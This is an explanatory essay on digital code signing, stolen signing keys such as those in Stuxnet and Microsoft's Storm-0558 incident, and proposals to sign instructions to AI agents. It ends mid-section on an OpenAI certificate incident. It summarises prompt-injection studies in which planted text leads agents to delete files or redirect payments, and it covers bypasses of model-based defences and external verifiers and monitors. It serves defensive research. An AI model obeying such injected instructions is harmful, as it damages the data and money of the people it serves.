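# Compromised code signing and its lessons for trusted instruction channels to AI

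## What a digital signature proves and how software signing works

A digital signature is a number, computed from a message and a secret key, that lets anyone check where the message came from and whether somebody has altered it since. In code signing, publishers sign the programs, device drivers and updates they ship, and the receiving computers check the signatures before installing or running the software. The practice exists because software travels over networks that neither the publisher nor the user controls, and a user cannot tell a genuine update from a forged one by looking at it. Designers now propose signing the instructions given to AI agents (AI systems that take actions through tools such as email, files or payments) in the same way.

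### Signing one short instruction

Suppose a finance manager wants to send the instruction "pay invoice 17" in a way the recipient can verify. The manager's computer first runs the text through a hash function, a public procedure that condenses a message of any length into a number of fixed length, called the hash. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen hash, or two different inputs that yield the same hash.

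The manager also holds a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The signing key, which the standards call the private key, stays secret and turns a hash into a signature. Anyone can have the public key, which is used only to check signatures. The scheme is secure only if it is infeasible to work out the signing key from the public key.

RSA, one of the signature algorithms that NIST approves, makes its keys by multiplying two prime numbers. In an example with small numbers, the primes are 3 and 11, their product is 33, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the signing key is the pair (33, 7). A toy hash adds up the alphabet positions of the message's letters and the values of its digits, divides the total by 33 and keeps the remainder. "Pay invoice 17" adds up to 127, which leaves 28. To sign the message, the computer raises 28 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the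 remainder, 19. The manager sends the message with the signature 19 attached.

The verifier, the program that checks the signature, raises 19 to the 3rd power to get 6,859, then divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 28. It also hashes the received message and gets 28. The numbers match, so the check succeeds. If someone changed "17" to "18" in transit, the hash of the received message is 29 while the signature still yields 28, so the check fails. The attacker would need a new signature that yields 29, and making one requires the signing key.

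This toy example is insecure in two ways. First, "Pay invoice 71" has the same digits as the original message and therefore the same hash, so the manager's signature would also be valid for an instruction to pay a different bill. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to make such pairs infeasible to find. Second, anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use them to recover the private key, 7. They subtract one from each prime, multiply the results to get 20, and look for a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. This attack is infeasible against real keys because the product of the primes is enormous. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Code Signing Certificates* (2026), the industry's own rules, require an RSA code-signing key to have at least 3,072 bits, or about 925 decimal digits.

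That distance is less certain to last than it was a year ago. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging signatures under old 1,024-bit RSA keys, though keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Attackers who sign malicious software have mostly not needed to break the mathematics. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious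 Windows files and excluded forgery by matching hashes because it had become largely impractical.

### From source code to the user's computer

The mathematics of a digital signature does not connect a key to a person. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. The signature will still verify against the public key that came with it. Software signing therefore needs a system around the mathematics, made up mostly of organisations and their procedures.

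Developers write a program as text, called source code, and keep it in a system that records every change. A build server, usually an automated machine, then translates the source code into the file that users' computers will run, and the signer signs that file. Human reviewers, if there are any, have mostly read the source code, so their review covers the signed file only if the build server translated the code faithfully.

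*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a paper from NIST and the US National Security Agency, describes what should happen next. The developers submit the file to a signing system, which checks who they are and whether they may request a signature. One or more approvers then examine the submission. Once they approve it, the system computes the hash and signs it with the production key, which is separate from the keys that developers use for test versions. The paper recommends that organisations consider requiring two people to approve each signing, and that whoever administers the signing system not submit code to it.

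The signing key is normally kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates and stores the key and signs with it internally, so the key never has to leave. Since June 2023 the CA/Browser Forum has required such hardware for every publicly trusted code-signing certificate. A publisher may own the device, rent one in a cloud service or leave the key with a specialised signing company.

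Before signing any software, the signer sends the public key to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks identities and whose certificates computers trust. Once the CA has confirmed the signer's identity, it issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to this named person or company. For an extended validation certificate, the CA investigates more closely, confirming among other things that the company legally exists, has a real place of business and has authorised the applicant.

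A certificate is itself a signed message, so a verifier needs the CA's public key to check it and a reason to trust that key. Usually, a higher CA vouches for the publisher's CA with another certificate, and this chain ends in a root certificate, which the root CA has signed for itself. Computers accept the root because the maker of the operating system, or of some other widely used software, chose to include it. Root keys generally sign only the certificates of the CAs below them, not software. The reason, according to Cooper and colleagues, is that higher CAs can revoke and replace a key stolen from a publisher or lower CA, whereas a stolen root key leaves a machine exposed until somebody changes the list of roots on it.

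When a user downloads the program, the operating system repeats the toy calculation above with real numbers. It hashes the file, compares the result with the signature, then follows the certificates upward until it reaches a root on its list. It should also confirm that the CA issued the certificate for signing code and that the certificate was valid at the relevant time. According to Zhao and colleagues, Windows warns of an unknown developer if the signature is missing or fails the check, or if the chain ends in an unknown root. If everything checks out, the user sees the publisher named as a verified developer.

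A code-signing certificate issued since March 2026 can be valid for at most 460 days (the limit used to be 39 months), but people run programs for far longer than that. Publishers therefore obtain a timestamp, which is a signed statement from an independent service that the signature existed at a given time. A verifier can then accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even years after the certificate expires.

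A CA can also revoke a certificate before it expires, which means that the certificate must no longer be trusted. The CA publishes the revocation in a revocation list, which is signed, regularly updated and available for verifiers to check. The CA/Browser Forum gives a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that an unauthorised person has obtained the signing key. The CA attaches a date to the revocation, and software should still accept programs timestamped before that date. Otherwise, revoking one certificate would disable every sound program the publisher had signed with it.

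Some software follows a different route, which changes who can sign it. With firmware, the software built into a device, one manufacturer often controls everything from development to the verifier and installs its own public key in the product. Makers of device drivers often have no signing key and submit their code to the operating system's vendor, which signs it. Similarly, an app store checks the developer's identity, vets the app to some standard and signs it with a key the store controls. Cooper and colleagues note that a device's owner can set it to install only apps signed this way.

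### What a valid signature establishes

A successful check shows that someone able to use the signing key signed these bytes. If the certificates are also valid, it shows that a CA once matched the key to a name. NIST treats a valid signature as showing that the key's owner signed the message, but its standard also states that this requires the owner to have kept the key secret. The verifier cannot test by calculation whether the owner did so.

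A signature covers only the bytes that were signed, so anything the signer wants it to cover has to be in the message. The instruction "pay invoice 17" contains no date or serial number, so anyone who keeps a copy can present it again next month, and the signature will still be valid. Old software has the same problem, because a release with a known security hole remains correctly signed. Cooper and colleagues propose putting the version number inside the signed data and having the verifier refuse anything older than what the machine already runs.

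Even a carefully written signed message does not show who controls the key now, whether the signer knew what they were signing, or whether the content is harmless or within the signer's rights.

A signature doesn't show who controlled the key, because a thief and the owner produce signatures with the same calculation. According to MITRE's *CAPEC-206*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, users and their tools will probably assume that code signed with a stolen key came from the legitimate developer and run it, as computers did with the Stuxnet worm. A hardware security module makes the key hard to copy. It does less against an intruder who takes over a computer that is allowed to send the module files for signing, since that intruder can get valid signatures without seeing the key.

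A valid signature does not prove that the signer knew what was being signed. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out that computers perform the arithmetic of signing: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." Stronger mathematics cannot ensure that the computer signs what the person intended. Malicious software on the finance manager's machine could display "pay invoice 17" but send "pay invoice 71" to the signing device, so the manager would sign an instruction they never saw. A company that signs the output of its build server is in much the same position. In 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly signed updates that intruders had altered. In cases like these, the signer would have good grounds to disown the signature, even though NIST lists the difficulty of doing so among the benefits of digital signatures.

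A code-signing certificate is not meant to show that software is harmless. The CA/Browser Forum states that it identifies the publisher, not any particular piece of software. The operating system's maker usually has not examined programs from independent publishers either, and the user or an administrator must decide whether to trust the publisher. Among the malicious files that Zhao and colleagues collected, 228,206 were outright malware, such as trojans and ransomware, carrying certificates from publicly trusted CAs. Since they gathered only files already flagged as malicious, the figure does not show what share of all signed software is dangerous, but it does show that a valid signature is no guarantee of safety. MITRE advises assessing software for weaknesses even when it is signed.

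A signature also doesn't prove that the signer had the authority to sign. A certificate might prove that the key belongs to the finance manager, but the manager might still have no authority to pay invoice 17, or anything above a certain sum. A verifier can enforce such limits only if somebody has given it a rule about who may sign what. Without one, it will treat every signature from a recognised key alike.

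The chain can break at four places, through an attack or an honest mistake. An attacker can steal the signing key or, if the cryptography is broken, calculate it. A CA can issue a certificate to an impostor. Someone can tamper with the content before it is signed, so that the legitimate signer puts a valid signature on it. And the withdrawal of trust can come too late or fail to reach the machines that need it, so any of the other failures can persist long after people discover it.

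## How AI systems recognise an authorised instruction

An AI agent that handles invoices reads emails, supplier web pages, attached files and the output of other programs, as well as its instructions. Any of these can contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, so when the finance manager sends "pay invoice 17", the agent needs a way to distinguish that message from the rest. A trusted instruction channel is a route by which instructions reach an AI system with authority, which comes either from the route itself or from a proof attached to the instructions. A settings page that only the operator can open is one example. An ordinary email inbox could be another, if the agent accepts only messages with a valid signature.

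To recognise an authorised instruction, an AI system must check who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender may order this particular action (authorisation). A bank clerk who recognises the manager's voice has authenticated the caller, but still needs to know whether the manager may move that much money out of that account. A digital signature helps only with authentication, so the system also needs a separate rule about who may order what.

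### Ranking instructions by their route

OpenAI's models judge an instruction's authority by the channel through which it arrived. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how the models should behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The top level, root, consists of fixed rules in the document itself that nobody can override in a conversation. Below it are system instructions, which only OpenAI may give, then instructions from developers (the customers who build products on OpenAI's models), then those from users. The lowest level, guidelines, consists of defaults that a user can override implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a pirate can override the default against swearing. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default.

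The model receives its input as a list of messages, each with a role label: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application sets the label, and the model cannot write it. A web page that claims to come from OpenAI therefore still arrives as a tool message. (Elsewhere, "system message" usually means any text that a developer or operator places in the input to rank above what the user writes. OpenAI splits this into system messages, which are its own, and developer messages.)

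A higher-ranking instruction can give authority to material that otherwise has none, as when a user asks an agent to work through the tasks listed in a file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that, since October 2025, models may in some cases treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The model has to judge whether these conditions are met. The notes also list updates to the *Model Spec* from December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenage users, and describe no change to the authority levels in either.

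A role label is only as reliable as the application that sets it. Developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that no model produced, and the model cannot determine whether there is a user separate from the developer. A developer message shows only that the text came through the developer's account. An intruder who took over the developer's program could send one with full developer authority, and it would look to the model like any other developer message.

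### Why a label inside the text is a weak boundary

Keeping the label outside the model's control protects the label but does not guarantee that the model acts on it. Before the model processes the messages, software turns them into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with markers where one message ends and the next begins. The model computes its answer from the whole sequence. It follows the markers only to the extent that training has taught it to, and prompt injection, the hiding of hostile instructions in material that an AI system reads, exploits the cases where training falls short. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can never cover every situation and models sometimes generalise from it in unintended ways.

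Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, applied simple classifiers to the internal values of four models. The classifiers identified whether a passage was labelled as system, user, memory or retrieved-document text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. When Leong removed the markers, accuracy fell to chance. The models evidently register the formatting, but the experiment gave no evidence that they represent how far a source deserves trust.

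Leong also gave models a simulated tool for deleting files and tested how they responded to a request planted in their input. GPT-5.5 never deleted anything in response to two versions of the request, but it did so in 81% to 100% of trials with four rewordings. Most of these failures occurred when the developer's instructions did not forbid deletion. Some models did far better, and an automated attacker failed in all 900 attempts on Claude Sonnet 5. But a good score on one day is hard to rely on, because behaviour can differ between backend versions that share a model name. Under identical settings, GPT-4.1 made the deletion call in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's backend versions and in 16 of 74 on another.

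### Signatures that the model checks

*Signed-Prompt* (2024), an early proposal, relies on the model to check whether a command is authorised. Authorised users sign only the sensitive commands within their instructions, and the model learns to recognise signed commands, either from its prompt or through fine-tuning (further training on examples). The method showed substantial resistance to several kinds of prompt injection in its tests. However, the model learns to recognise signed commands much as it learns to respect role labels, so the surrounding text may change its answer, whereas a verifier that runs the calculation from the previous section gives the same answer regardless of that text.

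Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, demonstrated the problem on FATH, another defence from 2024 that depends on the model's cooperation. FATH has the model sort its output into an authorised and an unauthorised part, and an ordinary program accepts only the authorised part. Without forging anything, the researchers got the model to put the hostile content in the authorised part. On question-answering tasks, their stronger attack succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-5-Chat and 49% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

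AI vendors already use signatures that their own servers check. Anthropic's API, for example, signs the reasoning a model produces with a key the company holds, and verifies the signature when the developer sends that reasoning back with the next request. The signature shows that the reasoning came from the model and that nobody has edited it, but it does not authorise any instruction.

### Authenticated prompts

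Later designs put the check in an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. The program allows or blocks the action that results from an instruction, regardless of how the model judged that instruction.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, start from the fact that agents write instructions for themselves. A user asks for an analysis of quarterly sales, and the agent derives a narrower prompt, such as a search for revenue figures in a particular report, and perhaps further prompts from that one. Hostile text in the report could steer any of them. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore turn each prompt P into a signed record:

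P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent)

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, and K_agent is the agent's signing key. The signature σ binds the prompt's text to its identifier, its parent prompt and a policy that limits the permitted actions. Each derived prompt also carries a copy of the user's original request.

A policy consists of a list of allowed resources A, a list of denied resources D and a set of constraints C, such as "read only". When the agent derives a child prompt, the system combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

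A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

C_child = the strictest of the three sets of constraints

The child prompt may use something only if all three policies allow it and none denies it. Suppose the manager's request allows payments of up to $1,000 and denies access to payroll records, while the payment tool accepts payments of up to $5,000. A prompt derived from the request can pay at most $1,000. If hidden text then persuades the agent to write a prompt asking for payroll records, that prompt inherits the denial. Derived prompts can only add restrictions, however long the chain grows, because the intersection of several lists contains only items that appear in all of them.

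A program at the tool looks up the agent's public key in a registry, verifies the signature on the request and fetches the tool's and organisation's policies itself. It refuses the action if any policy denies access to the resource or if the combined allowed list omits it. Requests also carry a sequence number, which stops an attacker from resubmitting an old request.

Authentication is the weaker half of this design, because the agent holds the key. The agent signs every prompt in the chain, including the first, which contains the user's request. A valid signature therefore shows that this agent issued the prompt under this policy, but it is evidence of what the user wanted only if the agent recorded the request faithfully. An agent under an attacker's influence can still produce valid signatures. The policies then limit the damage, but Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does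 not verify intent, prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, or show whether a policy is complete or correct. An $800 payment to the wrong supplier, for example, would pass. They propose having a second language model score how far each action has drifted from the original request, but they treat the score as advice.

The paper reports that the system detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms. This result is hard to assess because the full details of the evaluation were left for a later version.

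*HDP* (2026) describes a protocol for recording who delegated what to an agent. The first signature covers the identity of the human who gave the authority and the scope of what they authorised. Every agent that then handles the task adds a signed entry with its identifier, the time and a summary of the action, and no agent may alter or remove earlier entries. An auditor could use this record to trace a payment back to the manager who delegated the task.

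### Signing a plan step by step

Neural Cryptographic Services, a design that Weng and colleagues propose, goes further by having staff sign the actions an agent may take. Before the agent starts, an employee writes out the permitted steps in order and signs the plan with a key that the employee holds. A language model may interpret documents and draft tool calls, but it cannot carry them out. Just before a tool runs, a separate program called the verifier compares the proposed call with the signed plan.

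Suppose the manager wants the agent to read invoice 17, look up the supplier and pay an $85 bill. The plan has four blocks. The first only states the task in words and triggers no action. Each of the other three holds a template that names a tool and the values it may receive. The employee's software builds the blocks from last to first, so that each can contain the hash of the one after it.

| Block | Template | Block as sent |
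|---|---|---|
| B₁ | T₁: the task in words | T₁ ‖ H(B₂) |
| B₂ | T₂: read invoice 17 | T₂ ‖ H(B₃) |
| B₃ | T₃: look up its supplier in the approved list | T₃ ‖ H(B₄) |
| B₄ | T₄: pay $85 to payee P-UTIL-001 | T₄ ‖ a row of zeros |

The software then joins the hash of B₁ to the number of blocks, and the employee signs the result:

σ = Sign(K_staff, H(B₁) ‖ 4)

The hash, the number and the signature form the signed head of the plan. One signature covers all four blocks. If an attacker changed $85 to $500 in B₄, its hash would no longer match the one stored in B₃. Correcting B₃ would mean changing the hash in B₂, and so on back to the head, where the attacker would need a new signature.

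When the plan arrives, the system first checks the signature on the head and stores the hash it expects for B₁. It hashes B₁, confirms the match, and takes from that block the hash it should expect for B₂. It releases the template in B₂ only after these steps. The agent proposes to read invoice 17, the verifier finds that this fits the template, and the tool runs. The system then handles the supplier lookup in B₃ the same way. The agent cannot skip ahead to the payment, because the system has not yet released that template.

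Suppose hidden text in the invoice persuades the agent to send $500 to another payee. When the agent proposes that payment at the last step, the verifier rejects it because the amount and payee differ from T₄, even though the signature is valid and the tool is correct. The agent can still pay if it returns to the signed values. If it had already completed an earlier payment in the same plan, the rejection would not undo that payment.

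When a template fixes every value in advance, the agent has little left to decide. A template can also leave a value open within limits, for example by accepting any payee on an approved list, and the agent fills it in from what it has read. This makes the agent more useful, but the hidden text could then redirect the money to a different approved supplier. The security proof covers only actions outside the signed limits. The system also does not establish that the invoice is genuine. Weng and colleagues leave fabricated data to future work, and exclude free-form research and coding assistants, whose steps nobody can list in advance.

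Someone could also resubmit an old plan, as with the undated instruction in the previous section, because the signed head carries no date or serial number. To prevent this, staff would have to write one into a block and have a program check it.

### How the signed plans performed

Weng and colleagues first used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks with tools while hostile instructions appear in the material they read. An attack counted as successful if the agent made an unauthorised tool call or otherwise achieved the attacker's goal.

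| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, signed plan | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, signed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% | 0% | 69.4% | 75.0% |

The remaining 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini all came from one attack meant to make the model mention a hotel in its answer. The verifier checks tool calls, so it has no effect on the text of the answer.

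A second test resembled the invoice example. In 85 cases the agent had to call a financial tool with signed values, while injected text contained instructions to call the same tool with a different sum or recipient. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in every case against GPT-4o-mini, in 51.8% against DeepSeek-Chat and in 9.4% against GPT-5 Reasoning. With the signed plan it never succeeded. The low figure for GPT-5 Reasoning is weak evidence that the model resists the attack, because it made a valid call in only 12 of the 85 cases, and 8 of those 12 benefited the attacker.

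Attack strings that a search program had optimised against Llama3-8B, a small model, raised the attack's success rate from 3% to 84% when the model had no defence. With the verifier in place, the rate was zero, even though the model still tried to call the attacker's tool in 76% of cases.

TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace with longer office tasks, gives a better idea of how the defence affects performance. Over 30 tasks without attacks, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully completed five with no defence and four with the signed plan, and its average partial score fell from 32.8% to 26.9%. Under attack, the undefended agent followed the hostile instructions in six tasks and fully completed one, while the defended agent followed none and fully completed four. These numbers are small enough that a single task visibly changes the results. The cryptography took about a millisecond, but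 runs under attack lasted about 18 times as long because the agent had to keep replanning after refusals.

The new system stops a hijacked agent by comparing each tool call with its template, while the signature and hashes ensure that the verifier compares the call with what the employee signed. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo using the model Kimi 2.6, a system called Progent, which limits tool calls without requiring a signed plan, also let no attack through. Another test removed parts of the new system one at a time. When the program checked only the signature on the head, it ran plans whose steps somebody had reordered, edited or added to. Checking the hashes exposed the tampering, and comparing each call with its template blocked the unauthorised actions.

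### Valid credentials and unwanted actions

Leong tested a different kind of external monitor in the October 2026 version of the paper, which corrects and replaces an earlier one. The monitor first checks whether a record may enter the model's input, and later whether the model may perform a sensitive action. The first check uses a shared secret instead of a key pair. The program that writes a record computes a tag from the record's content and the secret, and the monitor recomputes the tag to check it. Any program that can check these tags can therefore also make them, which is not true of the signatures in the other designs.

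For the second check, the software running the agent issues a token, a short-lived permission for one kind of action in one place, such as deleting files in a particular folder. The model never receives the token. When the model tries to delete something, the monitor checks whether the token covers that location.

Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on real files in an isolated test environment. In 750 trials, the record was forged, altered, stale, already used or unsigned, and the monitor rejected every one before anything reached the model. In another 150, the record was properly signed and contained a deletion request, but no token existed. The models attempted a sensitive action 123 times, and the monitor blocked every attempt. It also blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside the area a token covered.

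These perfect scores show that the program followed its rules. Leong presents them as a test of correctness, since the checks will always reject a mismatched tag, and not as an estimate of how well the monitor would withstand an attacker who adapts. Much also depends on ordinary programming. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the model used a link that was inside the permitted folder but led out of it, and the simpler check in an earlier version of the monitor would have allowed all 34. In another test, the monitor accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because it computed a negative age and treated the record as fresh. Leong fixed that flaw.

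In 42 further trials, the record carried a valid tag, the software held a valid token, and the hostile content included a request for a deletion inside the area that the token covered. The deletion went through in 31 of them. The number rose to 36 when Leong repeated the experiment with a higher limit on the length of the models' answers. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Here a legitimate tool had signed content that an attacker controlled. The monitor correctly identified the record's source, and the token permitted the deletion, but nobody entitled to order the deletion had wanted it.

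These figures show the gap between authentication and authorisation. Leong's token gave permission to delete files in a folder but could not specify which deletions anyone wanted. A signed plan of the kind Weng and colleagues describe would narrow the gap by specifying which file to delete and when, but someone would have to decide on each deletion in advance. Leong also found that protection depends on covering every route into the model. Where the monitor checked tags only on stored memories, hostile text could still arrive as tool output.

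### The assumptions behind the guarantees

All of these designs move trust from the model to a key and the people or programs that use it. Weng and colleagues prove that an attacker without the signing key cannot get an unauthorised action past the verifier, but they assume that the keys remain secure under staff control. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that nobody has compromised the registry the verifier uses to match public keys to agents. Leong did not test an attacker who has the secret, but writes that all the guarantees about admitting records would then collapse. The prototype cannot replace or revoke its keys.

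*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), a companion paper, considers an attacker who steals one component's key. The thief could do only what the policies allow that component, so stealing the key of an agent that reads invoices would not give access to the payment system. But this limit holds only while the registry and the policy store remain trustworthy. It also protects less when the stolen key belongs to the finance manager, who is allowed to make payments.

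An attacker does not need to steal the key if they can get its holder to sign the wrong thing. The malicious software that swapped invoice 17 for invoice 71 in the previous section could also replace the payee in block B₄ before the manager signs. The agent's payment would then match the template exactly. The verifier would even block an agent that tried to pay the real supplier, and the log would record the theft as a payment the manager had authorised. The security proofs do not cover this attack, because they assume that the signing key has stayed secret and that its holder signs only what they intend.

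## Stolen and forged signing keys

The designs for signed instructions assume that nobody except the signer can use the signing key. Software publishers have long assumed the same, and thieves have repeatedly proved them wrong. They have taken keys from hardware makers and Microsoft, and in 2026 they came close enough to OpenAI's keys that the company replaced its certificates twice. Other attackers have forged signatures without stealing a key.

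### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis from the security company Symantec, concluded that it was designed to reprogram industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery in places such as power plants, and to hide the changes from the operators. The machinery was probably the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran.

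The worm got onto computers through flaws in Windows, one of which ran its code when a user merely opened a folder on an infected USB stick. It then installed two drivers, which run in the core of the operating system and can control almost everything else on the machine. One, mrxcls.sys, loaded the worm whenever the computer started, and the other, mrxnet.sys, hid its files. Both had valid signatures made with a key belonging to Realtek Semiconductor, a large Taiwanese chipmaker.

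Stuxnet could have run without these signatures. A version from June 2009 used an unsigned driver, and the 32-bit editions of Windows it attacked did not require signed ones. The signatures helped it avoid attention. Windows loaded the drivers without a warning, and anyone who looked at the certificate would have had no reason for suspicion, as Abrams (2010) pointed out in *Why steal digital certificates*, written for the antivirus company ESET.

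The attackers signed Stuxnet's drivers with Realtek's key in January 2010, nearly five months before a small Belarusian antivirus company reported the worm on 17 June. The antivirus company Kaspersky wrote on its research blog, Securelist, that revoking Realtek's certificate was not feasible because it would disable an enormous amount of legitimate Realtek software. VeriSign, the CA that had issued the certificate, revoked it anyway on 16 July. The next day ESET identified a new Stuxnet driver, signed with the key of another Taiwanese hardware company, JMicron Technology. VeriSign revoked that certificate within a week. The thieves could no longer sign new drivers, but Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* warned that the existing ones would still load.

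How the keys left the two companies remains unknown. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) ruled out the possibility that the attackers had tricked VeriSign into issuing them a certificate in JMicron's name. JMicron had used the same certificate to sign drivers for its own products, so the attackers had the company's real key.

Some people suspected Zeus, a malicious program known to steal certificates. Abrams doubted this, because Zeus targeted bank customers and its operators probably wanted website certificates. The two companies had offices in the same industrial park, which made Abrams suspect an insider. Falliere and colleagues suggested that someone may have entered both premises. Securelist left open whether an insider or malicious software was responsible. Kaspersky's systems had detected the JMicron-signed driver only twice, once in Russia and once in Ukraine,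 and its researchers never found the program that installed it.

The shared location is weak evidence of physical theft. F-Secure, another antivirus company, identified the park as Hsinchu Science Park, which houses hundreds of technology companies. In 2011, researchers found that Duqu, a spying program that shared code with Stuxnet, included a driver signed with the key of a third Taiwanese company, C-Media. C-Media has its headquarters in Taipei, so a thief with access to the park would not explain that case.

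The Stuxnet keys apparently stayed with one group of attackers. But in February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker NVIDIA and published two of its code-signing certificates with their keys. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for old certificates to keep older hardware working. Other criminals soon used the keys to sign password-stealing tools and remote-access programs.

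### Microsoft's token-signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the US government links to China read the email of senior US officials. It had stolen a token-signing key, which signs short-lived login or permission tokens rather than software.

When someone logs in to a cloud email account, a login service checks their password and any second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. It then uses a signing key to issue a token, a short signed statement that the bearer is a particular user and may read that user's mail for a limited time. The mail server accepts the token without repeating the login, so anyone who has the key can forge a token for any user the key covers, without that user's password or phone.

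The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the theft. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the Board's findings in 2024 as *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes the Board calling the intrusion "preventable" and blaming a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft.

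One error was that the key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, still worked in 2023. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old.

The key could also open more accounts than Microsoft intended. Microsoft had made it for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, and companies and governments had separate keys. But the software that checked tokens for company and government email did not properly check which kind of key had signed a token, so it accepted the consumer key as well. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack*, the key and this flaw together could have given the group access to any account in the world.

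The group used this access selectively. TechTarget reported 22 affected organisations, and the Board counted more than 500 affected people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached* reports that the State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected the intrusion on 15 June, before Microsoft did, and notified the company. The department paid for a more expensive licence whose extra logs recorded when someone opened messages in a mailbox, and its staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access. Customers without those logs could not have run the same check.

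Microsoft never established how the group got the key. In September 2023 it suggested that a crashing program had saved the key in a file, which later reached a less protected network where the intruders found it. In March 2024 it acknowledged that it had not found a crash file containing the key. By then it had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer that could break the cryptography.

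### Why a login key is the closer parallel

Stuxnet's makers still had to get their drivers onto each machine and run them, which required other flaws in Windows. The drivers also remained on the disk, where analysts could find and study them. Storm-0558 didn't need to install anything, because Microsoft's mail servers were already accepting requests from the internet and returned mail when they received a valid token.

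A stolen instruction key would work much the same way. The finance manager's agent is already running and has access to a payment tool, so a thief who could reach its inbox would only need to send "pay invoice 71" with a valid signature. Antivirus software would find no malicious file, and the instruction would look normal in the log. As at the State Department, the best chance of detection might be someone noticing the agent doing something unusual.

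Microsoft's failure to limit the key could also be repeated in AI instruction channels. Suppose a company has one key for signing instructions to the agents that answer customers' questions and another for the agents that make payments. If the payment agents' verifier checks only that an instruction was signed with one of the company's keys, an attacker who steals the customer-service key can use it to move money.

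In some respects the instruction key would be more dangerous. Storm-0558 used its tokens to read mail, whereas forged instructions could make an agent make payments, delete data and send messages. Unlike a mail server, a model might refuse a strange order, but Leong's deletion experiments suggest that this defence is unreliable. Replacing the key could also take longer. Microsoft ran both the login service and the mail servers, so it could block the stolen key without asking customers to install anything. A signing authority would have less control if thousands of companies ran their own verifiers.

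### OpenAI's macOS certificate

Axios is a free software library that programs use to send web requests, and developers download it more than 100 million times a week. In late March 2026, attackers took over a lead maintainer's account on npm, the service that distributes the library, and published malicious versions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers. According to CPO Magazine, the malicious versions were available for only three hours.

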